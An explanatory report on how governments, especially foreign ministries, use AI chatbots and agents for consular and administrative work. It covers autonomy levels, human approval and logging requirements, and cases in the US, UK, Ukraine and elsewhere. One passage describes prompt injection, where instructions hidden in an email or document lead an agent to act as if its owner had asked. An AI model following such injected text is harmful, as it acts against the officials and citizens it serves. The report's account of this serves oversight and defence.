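# Government use of autonomous AI agents for administrative and emergency tasks: oversight requirements and risks

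## What is an AI agent, and what changes when a government uses one?

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans steps and uses other programs to carry them out, with limited human intervention. Public bodies, including foreign ministries, have begun to move from chatbots, which answer questions, to agents that route requests, issue documents, change records and trigger payments. Foreign ministries' consular services help citizens in trouble abroad, and a mistake there can leave a person stranded. Governments therefore have to decide how much an agent may do without an official's approval, and who puts things right if the result is wrong.

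### From chatbot to agent

Most current agents are built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to produce text. These models are a form of generative AI, which the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes as AI that generates outputs resembling human-created content. A chatbot is a program that answers in conversation, now usually using such a model. If a traveller asks a chatbot about a stolen passport, it explains the procedure, correctly or not, but does not change her passport file. Any harm comes mainly through people who act on the answer.

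The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which advises federal staff, defines an AI agent as a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them to pursue set goals, often with nobody directing it, and that can adjust when conditions change. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance of May 2026 from six cyber security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, lists an agent's parts: a language model, external tools and data sources, a memory, and a planning workflow. According to this guidance, an agent differs from a plain language model because it can work towards an objective nobody has fully spelled out and make long-term plans for reaching it. "Agentic AI" is the usual official name for systems made of one or more agents.

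A tool is any software function that an agent can call, such as searching a database, sending an email or updating a case file. The Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* (2025), a British guidance series, describes how agents use tools. Developers register each tool with a plain-language description and a list of its inputs. The model reads the goal and the descriptions, then picks a tool. The surrounding software runs the tool and feeds back the result, and the model picks again. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency calls this cycle "perceive, reason, act". In conventional software, by contrast, a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance.

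This flexibility creates risks. In a deliberately extreme example from the Government Digital Service, a developer accidentally describes a pricing tool as a weather forecaster, and the model calls it to get the weather. A more likely mistake in a passport office would be giving nearly the same description to two tools, one that closes an enquiry and one that closes a passport record. Because everything reaches the model as text, an agent can also treat material it reads as instructions. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or a document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner.

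An automated decision is an official decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or partly, though the exact definition varies by law. The concept is older than that of an AI agent and distinct from it. A fixed formula that calculates a benefit can make an automated decision without any AI, and an agent that only reschedules appointments may never make one.

### Four levels of autonomy and one lost passport

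An agent's level of autonomy is how much it does without asking. The Government of Canada distinguishes four levels, using the example of scheduling a meeting. Assistive software suggests free times, and a person sends the invitations. A semi-autonomous system proposes a time and drafts the invitation for approval. A highly autonomous system is given a general instruction, such as to arrange a meeting next week with three named colleagues. It books the meeting, logs what it did and notifies the user. A system with adaptive autonomy also keeps monitoring the calendars, reschedules within set limits and passes exceptions to a person.

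A misbooked meeting does little harm, but mistakes in government work can do more, as in this invented case. A thief steals a traveller's passport on a Monday, her flight home leaves on Thursday, and she writes to her embassy. Somebody has to find her passport record and check that the writer is the person in it. Somebody also has to cancel the stolen passport so that nobody else can travel on it, and in this example the cancellation reaches border posts in other countries within minutes. Then somebody has to decide whether she qualifies for an emergency travel document and, if she does, charge her the fee and print the document.

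At the assistive level, the software reads her message, suggests which record is probably hers and lists the documents still missing. An official opens the record, writes to her, cancels the passport and decides about the new document. The software has changed nothing, so it has no actions to reverse. But if it puts the record of someone with the same name at the top of the list and the official doesn't check further, the official cancels the wrong passport.

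A semi-autonomous system prepares the whole file by filling in the application and drafting the cancellation and an approval with reasons. It then stops so that an official can read the file and approve or correct each item. Until the official approves them, anyone can discard the drafts. After approval, the cancellation goes to foreign border posts, and the embassy can send a correction but cannot be sure that every post has acted on it.

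With high autonomy, the official gives only a single instruction, such as "get this traveller a document before Thursday", with permissions granted in advance. The agent matches the record, cancels the passport, charges the fee, approves the application and sends the document to a printer at the nearest consulate. It logs these steps and notifies the official, who may read the notice within a minute or the next morning. By then, much of what the agent did may be irreversible. If the request came from an impostor, they may already have crossed a border on a genuine document in the traveller's name. If the agent cancelled the passport of someone with the same name, that person could be stopped at the airport and miss a flight, even if the record is later restored.

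An adaptive agent keeps acting after it sends a traveller's document to the printer. If the airline cancels her Thursday flight, the agent moves her collection appointment. If a printer breaks down, it sends the jobs to another consulate and reorders the queue. If the police hand in her stolen passport, a situation its rules don't cover, it refers the case to an official. Officials set the agent's limits beforehand and handle the exceptions, but they no longer have a single act to reverse when something goes wrong. If her new appointment delays someone else's and that person misses a connection, the consulate must first find out which of several hundred small changes caused the delay.

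A cancellation is equally final whether an official or an agent orders it. The levels differ in whether anyone looked first, and in how many other files the system has handled the same way before someone notices. The Government of Canada responds with two principles, bounded autonomy and recoverability. Bounded autonomy means setting limits in advance on an agent's data, tools, permissions and scope. It is close to the security rule of least privilege, which gives a user or an agent only the access its present task needs. Recoverability is the ability to pause an agent, reconstruct what it did and return the affected cases to a correct state. To support this, the Government of Canada wants a full log in a system the agent cannot alter, and a legal review to identify uses that are unsuitable because their effects cannot be fully undone. Several steps in the passport case might be unsuitable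 for this reason.

### Approving, watching and deciding

A human is "in the loop" if they must approve an action before it takes effect, and "on the loop" if they watch and can intervene but don't approve actions in advance. The Digital Transformation Agency places sensitive actions such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications in the first category. It also recognises a looser arrangement, "human out of the loop", in which staff only audit and sample actions afterwards.

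The assistive and semi-autonomous versions of the passport case keep a human in the loop. The highly autonomous version is harder to classify, because the official's actual role matters more than the label in the manual. The official is on the loop if they follow the log live and can stop the printer, but out of the loop if they only read the notification the next morning.

Canadian federal staff are expected to build in a confirmation step before any action that alters a system's state, such as sending, spending or updating a record, unless the expected impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivially reversible. Cancelling a passport meets neither condition. In Australian Cyber Security Centre guidance, six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive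 tasks, which on a plain reading excludes most of this case. Approval can still become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking even when other evidence contradicts it.

The kind of act the agent performs matters, as does the human's role. Advice, such as a suggestion that a record probably belongs to the applicant, leaves the outcome open. A decision settles the applicant's position, for example by finding her entitled to a travel document. Execution puts the decision into effect, in this case by printing the document. An agent can execute without deciding, by printing what an official has approved, and a system can decide without executing anything.

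In practice, it is hard to separate advising from deciding. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, point out that even an agent that only compiles evidence makes small discretionary choices about what to include and how to present it. If the summary of the traveller's file omits that she reported two other passports lost last year, the software has influenced the case before the official approves it. Triage, the sorting of requests by urgency or type so that the most serious come first, also looks like advice, but during an evacuation it may be the only decision that matters for the person at the bottom of the list. US federal policy covers some of these situations with the term "high-impact", which applies when an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on rights, safety or access to services. The EU's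 term is "high-risk".

### What sets a public body apart

A travel company could run much the same software on its bookings, but under different legal rules. A company may generally do anything the law does not forbid, while a public body needs a legal power for everything it does. If a statute gives a particular officer the power to cancel passports and does not allow that officer to delegate it to a machine, an agent's cancellation may be invalid even if it was correct.

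Public bodies must usually also give reasons for their decisions, in terms that the person affected can challenge and a court can examine. Agents make this harder because they select their own tools as they run, and the Government Digital Service warns that engineers may be unable to tell which route an agent followed to a result. A language model can always write reasons for refusing a travel document, but they may not describe what led to the refusal. Official guidance therefore stresses record-keeping. Canadian departments must log the tools an agent used, the actions it took and the approvals people gave. They must also comply with record-keeping rules and litigation holds, which are orders to preserve material for a court case. However, the six agencies found that agents' logs are often very large, repetitive and loosely structured, which makes the meaningful entries difficult to extract.

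The traveller also cannot ask a different state for her passport, the way a customer who dislikes one airline's booking agent can try another airline. If her embassy's system rejects her, she can only complain, appeal or go to court, and none of these is likely to help before Thursday.

Rystrøm and colleagues note that much public-sector work is well documented, consistently structured and repetitive, which suits it to automation and may make oversight easier. But they stress that public bodies must meet unusually strict requirements of fair process, neutrality and transparency, and that breaches can undermine citizens' trust in government.

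### How capable agents are in late 2026

Agents are now very capable at software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon grew about sixfold in the nine months to January 2026 (METR, 2026). In May, METR added a warning to its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the November update adds tasks that take people far longer, and some capabilities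 are still improving exponentially.

Results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Casework has some of both. The tasks behind METR's earlier horizons are mainly in software, machine learning and cyber security. They are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them. Most jobs involve other people and aren't scored this way. Helping a distressed traveller who gives two different dates of birth, for example, is not a well-specified task. A passport office also could not accept a 50% success rate. In its January note, METR cautioned that some tasks where reliability is critical and checking is difficult need success rates of 98% or more to be worth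 automating. Even at 98%, a consular service handling 10,000 lost passports a year would mishandle 200 of them.

In an example from METR, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and varied from run to run on the rest. An office can learn not to give the agent tasks it always fails. Inconsistent results are worse for a public body, because two citizens with the same facts may get different answers.

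*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently an agent performs when it repeats the same task. The score for each task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and the scores are averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds at a task scores 1, and so does one that always fails, since both are consistent. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds five times in ten scores zero. The paper also assesses robustness to altered conditions, whether an agent's stated confidence predicts its success, and how severely it violates set constraints. Across 15 models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since those results in early 2026, but a higher average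 success rate would not be enough to show it.

Governments have hardly any benchmarks to consult on how agents perform in public administration. Rystrøm and colleagues screened 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks, looking for tests that use realistic public-sector tasks, follow a process from start to finish, and report cost and fairness as well as success. No benchmark met all their criteria. To find out how an agent would handle lost passports, a ministry will have to test it on the ministry's own cases.

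## What do foreign ministries use AI for, and how far does it act alone?

Judging by what foreign ministries have published, most of the AI they run translates, looks things up, drafts text or sorts messages, which is the assistive level in the lost-passport example. A few systems also write to official records. Most agents are still only planned, although the US State Department began a funded agent project in July 2026. Ministries announce plans and working systems in similar language, so the two are easy to confuse.

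### The US State Department's chatbot

The US State Department launched an internal chatbot called StateChat in 2024. Staff use it to translate and to search the foreign affairs manual, the department's rulebook, according to Government Executive's *State Department hopes to use agentic AI to assist employee tasks* (2025). Kelly Fletcher, the department's chief information officer, gave the example of an employee who needs to take a cat to Conakry. StateChat lists the relevant policy passages, and the employee opens them or asks for a summary. The employee can check the summary against the text, and neither step changes anything in another system.

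StateChat has spread quickly. It grew from about 150 testers to 8,000 users in five months, according to an unofficial summary that Owen Ambur compiled with ChatGPT from the State Department's *Department of State Generative AI Playbook* (2026), a guide for other agencies. Fletcher counted 45,000 to 50,000 users in September 2025, out of a workforce of 80,000. MeriTalk's *State Dept Releases GenAI Playbook* reports over 62,000 users by June 2026, at 98% of US diplomatic posts. Those users make up about 78% of staff, but the published counts do not separate daily users from people who tried it once.

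The first version of StateChat had no connection to the department's other systems and deleted each conversation after 24 hours. According to Ambur's summary, the department spent about a year obtaining a high-level security authorisation, which allows StateChat to draw on internal reports, cables (formal reports diplomats send home) and other sensitive but unclassified material. Staff have built more than 120 projects on the same platform, including tools for managing crises. If they go on to build agents there, those agents could have easy access to sensitive material from the start.

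The department has planned at least one use with more at stake than looking up rules. In June 2025, Reuters' *US State Department cable says agency using AI* (2025) described an internal cable announcing that StateChat would help pick members of the Foreign Service Selection Boards, which decide on promotions. The chatbot would not judge diplomats' performance, but the choice of panel members can affect who gets promoted, so a diplomat who was passed over would have good reason to ask whether anyone checked the software's choices.

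Political decisions can also change which model a ministry's software runs on. Defense One (2026) reported in March that the department had moved StateChat from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, following a directive from President Trump on 27 February. Staff with custom assistants running on Claude had until 6 March to move them. The new model's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than the old one's, so answers drawn only from training data would be more out of date. A forced switch would be a bigger problem with an agent, because the department would have to test again whether it picks the right tools and stays within its limits. GPT-4.1 is also older than GPT-5, whose uneven results METR described, so measurements of the best agents of late 2026 are a poor guide to the software that diplomats were using.

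An older system seems to act more independently than StateChat. The State Department uses AI to help decide which old cables it can declassify. In *State AI Pilot Results* (2024), the department reported that this had cut the volume for people to review by 80% and made decisions more consistent. This suggests that software settled most cables without a person reading each one. That may be a reasonable trade-off for cables from 1998, but the department cannot take back a secret it has published.

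### The State Department's plans for agents

In September 2025 Fletcher said she wanted software that would both tell her how much leave she had and file the leave slip, which is in a different system. The department's data and AI strategy, published on September 30, included agents for administrative workflows, crisis response and oversight of foreign aid, according to MeriTalk.

The State Department was still "at an exploration stage" with AI agents in April 2026, its acting chief data and AI officer, Amy Ritualo, said in FedScoop's *State Department eyes agentic AI for taking on ‘high-volume workflows’* (2026). She named staff relocations as a promising task. Thousands of diplomats move every two or three years, some with pets or children who need schools, and the process involves dozens of the department's systems. An agent would coordinate the steps. The work is repetitive, but the steps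 depend on each other, so a wrong arrival date could carry over into the shipping, housing and school arrangements.

Ritualo also said that employees would be responsible for their agents' actions, and that agents would not make foreign policy decisions. Staff could still use agents to look for weaknesses in a policy, which gives the agents some influence through the objections they raise or omit.

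The most informative trial so far is in cyber security. Ray Romano, who helps run the State Department's cyber investigations, told FedScoop that an agent can analyse the malware on a thumb drive in 25 minutes, while a person needs four days (*State Department is testing agentic AI to ‘buy back time’ for workers*, 2026). The agent was running in a sandbox, a test environment cut off from live work. Romano's team was comparing its output with analyses that people had already completed, to measure its error rate and the time saved. A consular service could test an agent on closed passport cases in the same way. Romano gave no error rate in May 2026, so it is unclear how much time the agent would save, since an analyst might need days to find what it missed.

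The department now also has money for agents in ordinary office work. Will (2026), in *New TMF investments*, reports a $17.3 million project paid for by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for agencies' technology. The project started in July 2026, and by the beginning of October the fund had transferred more than half the money. It has three parts:

- streamlining help-desk processes
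- helping with research and scenario planning
- letting employees build their own automated agents

The fund says that a person will review "every automated decision". How much this promise covers depends on what the department counts as a decision. A help-desk agent that closes a diplomat's request for access to a system has fairly clearly made a decision. It is less clear whether a research agent has made one when it reads forty cables and leaves thirty out of its summary. Agents that employees build themselves pose a further difficulty, because the reviewer may be the person who built the agent and wants it to save time. People may also be unable to review so many decisions properly, and the time they spend reviewing reduces the savings.

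Since October 2026, the State Department has written "super intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence", so anyone following the project in official documents will need to search for both terms. The new term doesn't indicate what the software can do. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) report in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* that an internal cable extended President Trump's change of terminology to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records.

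### How much time does StateChat save?

The fund also put $18.2 million into StateChat. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* gives three figures for the time saved. The table converts each to hours a year, assuming 52 weeks. The first row also assumes that all 62,000 users save the average amount.

| Published figure | Hours a year |
|---|---|
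| 2 hours per user per week | about 6.4 million |
| 20,000 hours per week across top uses | about 1 million |
| Nearly 2 million hours in 2026 | nearly 2 million |

The second and third figures are compatible, because the 20,000 hours cover only the top uses and smaller uses could account for the rest. If the first figure applies to everyone, it is much too high to fit the third, but the two would match if about 19,000 people saved two hours in a typical week. That is plausible if the average comes from a survey of regular users, but the fund does not explain how it arrived at any of the numbers.

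The fund's dollar estimates for StateChat and the new agent project are hard to reconcile. It values the nearly 2 million hours saved with StateChat at $94 million, or about $47 an hour. It expects the agent project to save more than 100,000 hours a year once fully running, and values the time savings at about $15 million in the first year and $20 million in the second. At $47 an hour, $20 million would equal about 425,000 hours. Either the fund expects to save far more than 100,000 hours, or it values an hour of this work at several times the StateChat rate.

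A saving of two hours a week is believable. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study in which AI users reported saving 5.4% of their time, or a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. But both figures are self-reported, and someone who drafts a cable faster may not count the time a colleague spends correcting it.

### The UK's enquiry service

The UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) uses a language model to deal directly with the public in its Consular Digital Triage service, which runs on 215 embassy web pages. *The future of Artificial Intelligence in government is trust-first* (Sykes, 2025) explains how the service handles a question. Sykes is head of AI products at Caution Your Blast, which built the service.

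Suppose the traveller from the earlier example is British and types that her passport has been stolen and she flies on Thursday. The service strips out personal data, and a language model identifies her question. The service then shows her its interpretation of the question in plain English, along with an answer that the FCDO wrote and approved beforehand. If the answer doesn't fit, she can rephrase the question or pass it to a member of staff. People in distress or danger can go straight to a person.

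The model therefore selects answers rather than writing them. Apolitical's *Consular Digital Triage*, which reproduces the government's description, says the system suggests only vetted templates. David Gerouville-Farrell, who worked on the design, told Cavanaugh in *UK bets big on AI-driven diplomatic services* that a freely writing chatbot might invent an answer that put someone in danger, and that prompt injection could make it produce something embarrassing. With a fixed set of answers, an attacker should be able to do little more than call up the wrong one.

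The remaining risk is that the service gives accurate information that doesn't answer the traveller's question. She might need an emergency travel document by Thursday and get the page on renewing a passport by post. Showing her how the service interpreted her question is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on her noticing the difference, and she may not know that emergency documents exist.

The service doesn't plan steps or change records, so it isn't an AI agent in the usual sense, although the FCDO described it as "an AI agent" in a parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office*. Unusually, officials approve every possible reply in advance instead of checking each one before the traveller sees it. This works for providing information, because a limited number of texts can cover most questions, but it would not work for verifying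 a traveller's identity.

The FCDO's contact centre receives 500,000 consular enquiries a year, but only about 100,000 are written enquiries, which the service was designed to handle. Descriptions of the service often use the larger figure. Cavanaugh's calculation does too, and it overstates the improvement by assuming that response times would fall from ten days to five seconds for all half a million enquiries. Callers were not waiting ten days. A minister told Parliament in January 2025 that staff answer calls within a target of two minutes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Diplomatic Service* (2025).

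The published results all come from people who built the service. Sykes writes that the service reduced written enquiries by 80% and calls by up to 50% in three months. Gerouville-Farrell told Cavanaugh that 85% to 95% of users left after doing something like clicking a recommended link. Among people who still contacted staff, the AI had suggested the correct answer 95% of the time.

These results are encouraging, but they don't identify people who received a wrong answer, believed it and left, who matter most for safety. Those people would count as successes in the click figures and would not appear in the 95%. A fall in enquiries could also mean either that people found their answer or that they gave up. To tell these outcomes apart, the FCDO would need to follow up a sample of users who never contacted staff.

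The official totals don't obviously show such a large drop either. If written enquiries fell by 80% and all other contacts by half, 500,000 a year would become about 220,000. But Parallel Parliament's *Diplomatic Service* (2026) records a minister saying in March 2026 that the FCDO had answered over 400,000 requests for consular support in the last full financial year. The two counts may use different definitions, and part of that year probably came before the service was available worldwide. Still, the supplier's percentages aren't a sound basis for planning staffing until the FCDO has published its own.

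### The UK's ministerial mailbox

A second FCDO tool, Correspondence Triage, handles emails to ministers and officials. Cavanaugh uses the same name for the consular service, but the email tool is a separate system and acts more independently than that service. The FCDO published a detailed record of the email tool in December 2025.

The mailbox has received an average of 30,540 emails a month since March 2024. The tool processes each email first, extracting the sender's details, identifying the intended minister and the subject, and classifying it as needing forwarding to another department, a standard reply or a new case. If a case is needed, the software enters the details in the case management system. Staff check the record only after the software has created it, and can overwrite the details. They also write, sign off and send the replies. The steps follow a fixed order, so this is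 conventional automation that uses language models, not an agent.

The FCDO reports that the main classifier, which runs on GPT-4.1, is right about 60% of the time. If that held for the whole mailbox, about 12,000 emails a month would start out in the wrong category. In user testing, other parts of the tool were right 90% of the time about whether an email needed a reply and 95% of the time about whether an internal email had asked for a particular type of case.

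The old classifier is a reason to be cautious about test scores. The FCDO lists its accuracy as 73%, but also says that it turned out to be right only about 34% of the time. The record gives no reason for the difference. One likely reason is that the higher score comes from examples similar to the 454 the FCDO had trained it on, and real emails were messier.

Another weakness is that Microsoft, whose platform the tool runs on, filters content it considers offensive or too sensitive, and the model then returns nothing useful. The FCDO works around this by labelling such emails as offensive and leaving them for a person to review. People write to a foreign ministry about torture, hostage-taking and the deaths of relatives, so the emails set aside may include some of the most serious ones, and it matters a great deal how quickly someone reviews them.

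A minister said in April 2026 that FCDO staff use AI for administrative tasks, research and arranging information into templates, but not to draft policy advice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office* (2026).

### South Korea, the UAE, Canada and Ukraine

South Korea has the most explicit plan to move from assistance to agents. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Full-Scale Launch of “AI in Diplomacy”* (2025) announced a three-year project that would begin with an assistant for staff, then add AI to support decision-making, and then services for the public. The system runs on a private cloud inside the ministry's own network, which keeps diplomatic data away from outside services. The ministry finished the first phase and started pilot services at the beginning of 2026. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs Holds Kick-off Meeting*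 (2026), the second phase includes reasoning models, a "transition to Agentic AI" and use at missions in Asia. The ministry uses "Agentic AI" to mean several agents working towards a shared objective. The announcements contain no results from the pilots and do not say which actions will need an official's approval. The ministry also wants AI to support strategic decisions, which the State Department has at least said publicly that people will make.

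The United Arab Emirates opened what it calls a Smart Mission in Seoul in May 2024. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *MoFA launches first Smart Mission abroad* (2024) promises full consular services around the clock, using AI and facial recognition. These include authenticating documents and issuing return documents, which let a citizen without a passport travel home. A hologram answers questions in Arabic, Korean and English. As described, the mission comes closest to the highly autonomous version of the lost-passport case. But the ministry does not say whether the software approves return documents or an official in Abu Dhabi approves them and the machine in Seoul only prints them, so the mission's level of autonomy is unclear. The ministry reported no error rates or user numbers at the launch.

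Canada's DiploAgent is a small pilot. *The DiploAgent*, a set of slides on the government's collaboration site GCcollab, describes agents that respond to news events by writing a media summary, updating a briefing note or recommending whom a diplomat should meet. Agents wrote all of one sample briefing note and keep it up to date, using only external sources. When the slides were written, 23 participants had received products directly and more than 50 others through a distribution list. The agents had produced over 100 documents, about 80 of them daily or weekly briefs. The team found strong interest, but also that developing a good product takes time and works best when subject experts improve it repeatedly. The agents start work on their own, but their output is still text for a person to read. If nobody checks an automatic update before it goes out, a mistaken news report could reach an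 ambassador as a ministry briefing.

Ukraine's system is the least autonomous. In 2024 the foreign ministry introduced Viktoria Shi, an AI-generated video presenter modelled on a singer, to deliver consular news to the public and journalists. According to Ukrinform's *MFA Ukraine presents “digital spokesperson” for consular affairs*, the aim is to save diplomats' time, and the ministry has kept its human spokesperson. The main danger is that anyone with similar software could fake a statement telling Ukrainians abroad what to do, so each genuine video carries a QR code linking to the same text on the ministry's website.

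### Visas

AI in visa work can affect people far more than AI on a help desk, because a refusal or revocation determines whether someone may travel, study or stay. It is also harder to find out about. *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications*, a law firm overview by Kalmykov from January 2026, describes a rapid expansion across immigration and visa decisions. In Britain, where the interior ministry decides visas, the government has published a record of a tool that routes visit visa applications by complexity. The government says trained staff still make the final decisions, but an applicant whose case the tool marks as complex may face a longer wait or closer questioning.

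The best-known American case is "Catch and Revoke", which became public in March 2025 through news reports of AI-assisted reviews of foreign students' social media accounts. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* describes it as a joint effort by the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security to monitor thousands of people they suspected of misusing visas. The government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas in 2025 and placed some of the holders in removal proceedings. It remains unclear how much of the monitoring was done by software and whether an official examined each person's file before revoking the visa, so it is also unclear whether AI only assisted officials or came close to making the decisions itself.

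Some of the revocations in 2025 may have needed no AI. Lawyers challenging them say thousands of students became targets because their names came up in a search of the National Crime Information Center, a federal police database. A name can be in the database for many reasons, including a charge that prosecutors later dropped. If nobody checks why a name is there, an ordinary database search can produce mistakes on the same scale as an AI agent.

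The legal challenges concern the government's powers and students' rights more than software. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), the plaintiffs challenge one provision on deportation and another on revoking visas, citing the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The government argued that they had no standing to sue, but the court let the case continue and issued a further decision in August 2026.

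In April 2025, the Presidents' Alliance on Higher Education and Immigration, which represents university leaders, and other organisations filed a separate lawsuit in Boston over the mass visa revocations, according to The PIE News' *US court rejects Trump bid to dismiss lawsuit over visa revocations* (2026). The Justice Department argued that courts had no power to review the revocations. On 20 March 2026, Judge Patti Saris disagreed and allowed most of the case to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal* (2026). Her ruling did not settle whether the revocations were lawful. If the case goes further, the State Department may have to explain how it chose whose visas to revoke, including any part that software played.

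## How do other public bodies use AI agents?

Outside foreign ministries, the clearest example of an agent serving the public is in Ukraine, where people can get an official certificate by asking in a chat. Most other governments are at an earlier stage. The US and the UK are building chat services that should later handle applications, and US departments are paying for AI that sorts cases before officials work on them.

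### Certificates by chat in Ukraine

Diia is the Ukrainian government's app and web portal for public services. In 2025 the government added an AI assistant, Diia.AI, to the portal. It can issue an official certificate of a person's income. Estonia, Singapore and the UK already had AI assistants on government platforms, but according to GovInsider's *Ukraine launches world’s first government AI agent*, no other government had delivered a service directly in the chat. For most other requests, Diia.AI works as an ordinary chatbot. If someone writes that their home is damaged, it suggests the state's eRecovery compensation scheme and explains how to apply, but it doesn't submit the application for them.

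A tenant who has to prove her income to a landlord can ask for an income certificate in the Diia.AI chat. The language model works out which service she means, and Diia generates the document and gives it to her. GovInsider does not describe the steps in between. Most likely, the model only picks the service, and conventional software then copies her earnings from a state register onto the certificate. In that case, the model could fetch the wrong document but could not get the amount wrong. If the model wrote the amount itself, it could produce a genuine certificate with a false income on it. Either way, a mistake in the register would carry over to the certificate, as it would have before Diia.AI existed.

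Ukraine's Diia.AI assistant became available in the Diia phone app in May 2026 with three new services (Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026). Users can request a residency certificate for themselves or for their child, and Diia.AI generates it within minutes. It also notifies drivers of traffic fines in the chat and gives them a payment link. It sends these messages without being asked, but it can take no other action on fines, and the driver decides whether to pay. The bigger risk may be fraud, because drivers who get used to official payment links in a chat could more easily fall for a fake one.

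The announcement does not say whether an official approves each certificate. Delivery within minutes suggests that nobody does, at least in routine cases. Skipping this approval is easier to defend for a certificate than for a passport, because a certificate restates what the state already has on record and leaves an official little to decide. The main difficulty is confirming the applicant's identity, which Diia presumably does at login. For a child's certificate, the system must also confirm that the applicant is the child's parent.

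In May, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation described Diia.AI as an open beta, a test version that anyone can use, and said it was "still learning". The ministry did not report an error rate or how many certificates had been issued. Beta status is a reasonable warning to the person using the chat, but a landlord or bank will treat the certificate as official even if the software is still being tested. The ministry would need to check a sample of certificates against the original requests, because a user who gets the wrong document may try again without reporting it.

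Ukraine wants to use AI agents for much more than certificates. The ministry describes an "Agentic State" in which people say what they want and an agent does the complex work. When Diia.AI launched on the portal, the government planned to bring it to the app and add five services. By May, Diia.AI was in the app and the government had added three services, none of which required the software to weigh evidence or choose between applicants.

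### America.gov and the first US passport

The US government launched the chatbot America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single entrance to federal services. It answers questions using more than 29,000 official sources and links to them. The National Design Studio, a White House team of designers and engineers, built it, and the General Services Administration, which provides shared services to federal agencies, operates it. According to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026), the chatbot runs on two commercial models, xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini.

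People can use the US government's chatbot site without an account, ask questions aloud in English, Spanish or French, and upload a letter from an agency to ask what it means. Oberoi (2026), in *The US government now has an AI chatbot*, notes that the chatbot can guide someone through an application but cannot file it. A retired person who asks about Social Security, for example, learns when and where to claim a pension and what information to have ready, but must claim it elsewhere.

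A chatbot that cannot take actions can still affect access to services if it becomes the usual way people reach them. According to Scribner, America.gov said at launch that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, contradicting President Trump, and later began declining some political questions. This change probably did not deprive anyone of a benefit, but it shows that the operators can change, after launch, what the site will discuss. If the site also began declining questions about eligibility, some people could remain unaware of help they are entitled to.

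The US government intends to let people complete forms, applications and renewals on America.gov from early 2027. At the site's launch, President Trump signed an order directing all agencies to integrate their websites with it, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump unveils AI chatbot for US government services* (2026). The order also makes Login.gov, the federal sign-in service, the way to verify users. In early November the site still mainly sent people to other websites, according to FedScoop's *Next up for America.gov?* (2026).

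Passports will be the first real test. Dille (2026), in *State Department to pilot online passport applications for first-time applicants*, reports that applicants will reach a new pilot through America.gov. Sanchez (2026), in *New Online Passport Application Process for Newly Naturalized Cubans Starts Monday*, describes how it works:

1. The applicant answers questions on America.gov to find out whether she qualifies.
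2. Login.gov checks her identity document, uses facial recognition to confirm that she is a live person, and asks for her Social Security number and address.
3. She returns to America.gov, reviews her details, adds any that are missing and uploads a photo.
4. She records a video in which she declares, under penalty of perjury, that everything is true.
5. A passport agent, who is a human official, reviews the video and the other material before processing the application. If the application succeeds, she gets the passport by post.

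None of this requires an AI agent, and an official still has to review each application. Mary Bati, the National Design Studio's chief information officer, called the site a "doorway" and said her team was not adjudicating passports. The pilot saves online applicants a trip to the post office, but they still pay a $35 execution fee on top of the $130 application fee because the State Department has to review the oath and the evidence of identity.

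The pilot may conflict with the law. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Passport Services* (2026), updated on 2 November, states that the law requires first-time applicants to verify their application in person, and that the department has acknowledged this. But Sanchez describes a process with no appointment or office visit. Both accounts can be right only if the department has found a way to treat a recorded oath as meeting the requirement, or if some applicants will have to appear in person.

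Sanchez and Bati also give different dates. Sanchez gives a start date of 16 November 2026 and an end date of 20 November 2027, while Bati expected passport applications to begin in December and most Americans to be able to apply online by the end of 2027. The first phase is open to adults in the United States who became citizens by naturalisation or who once had a passport but don't qualify for an ordinary renewal. Applicants abroad have to wait for a later phase, so the pilot would not yet help an American whose passport is stolen overseas.

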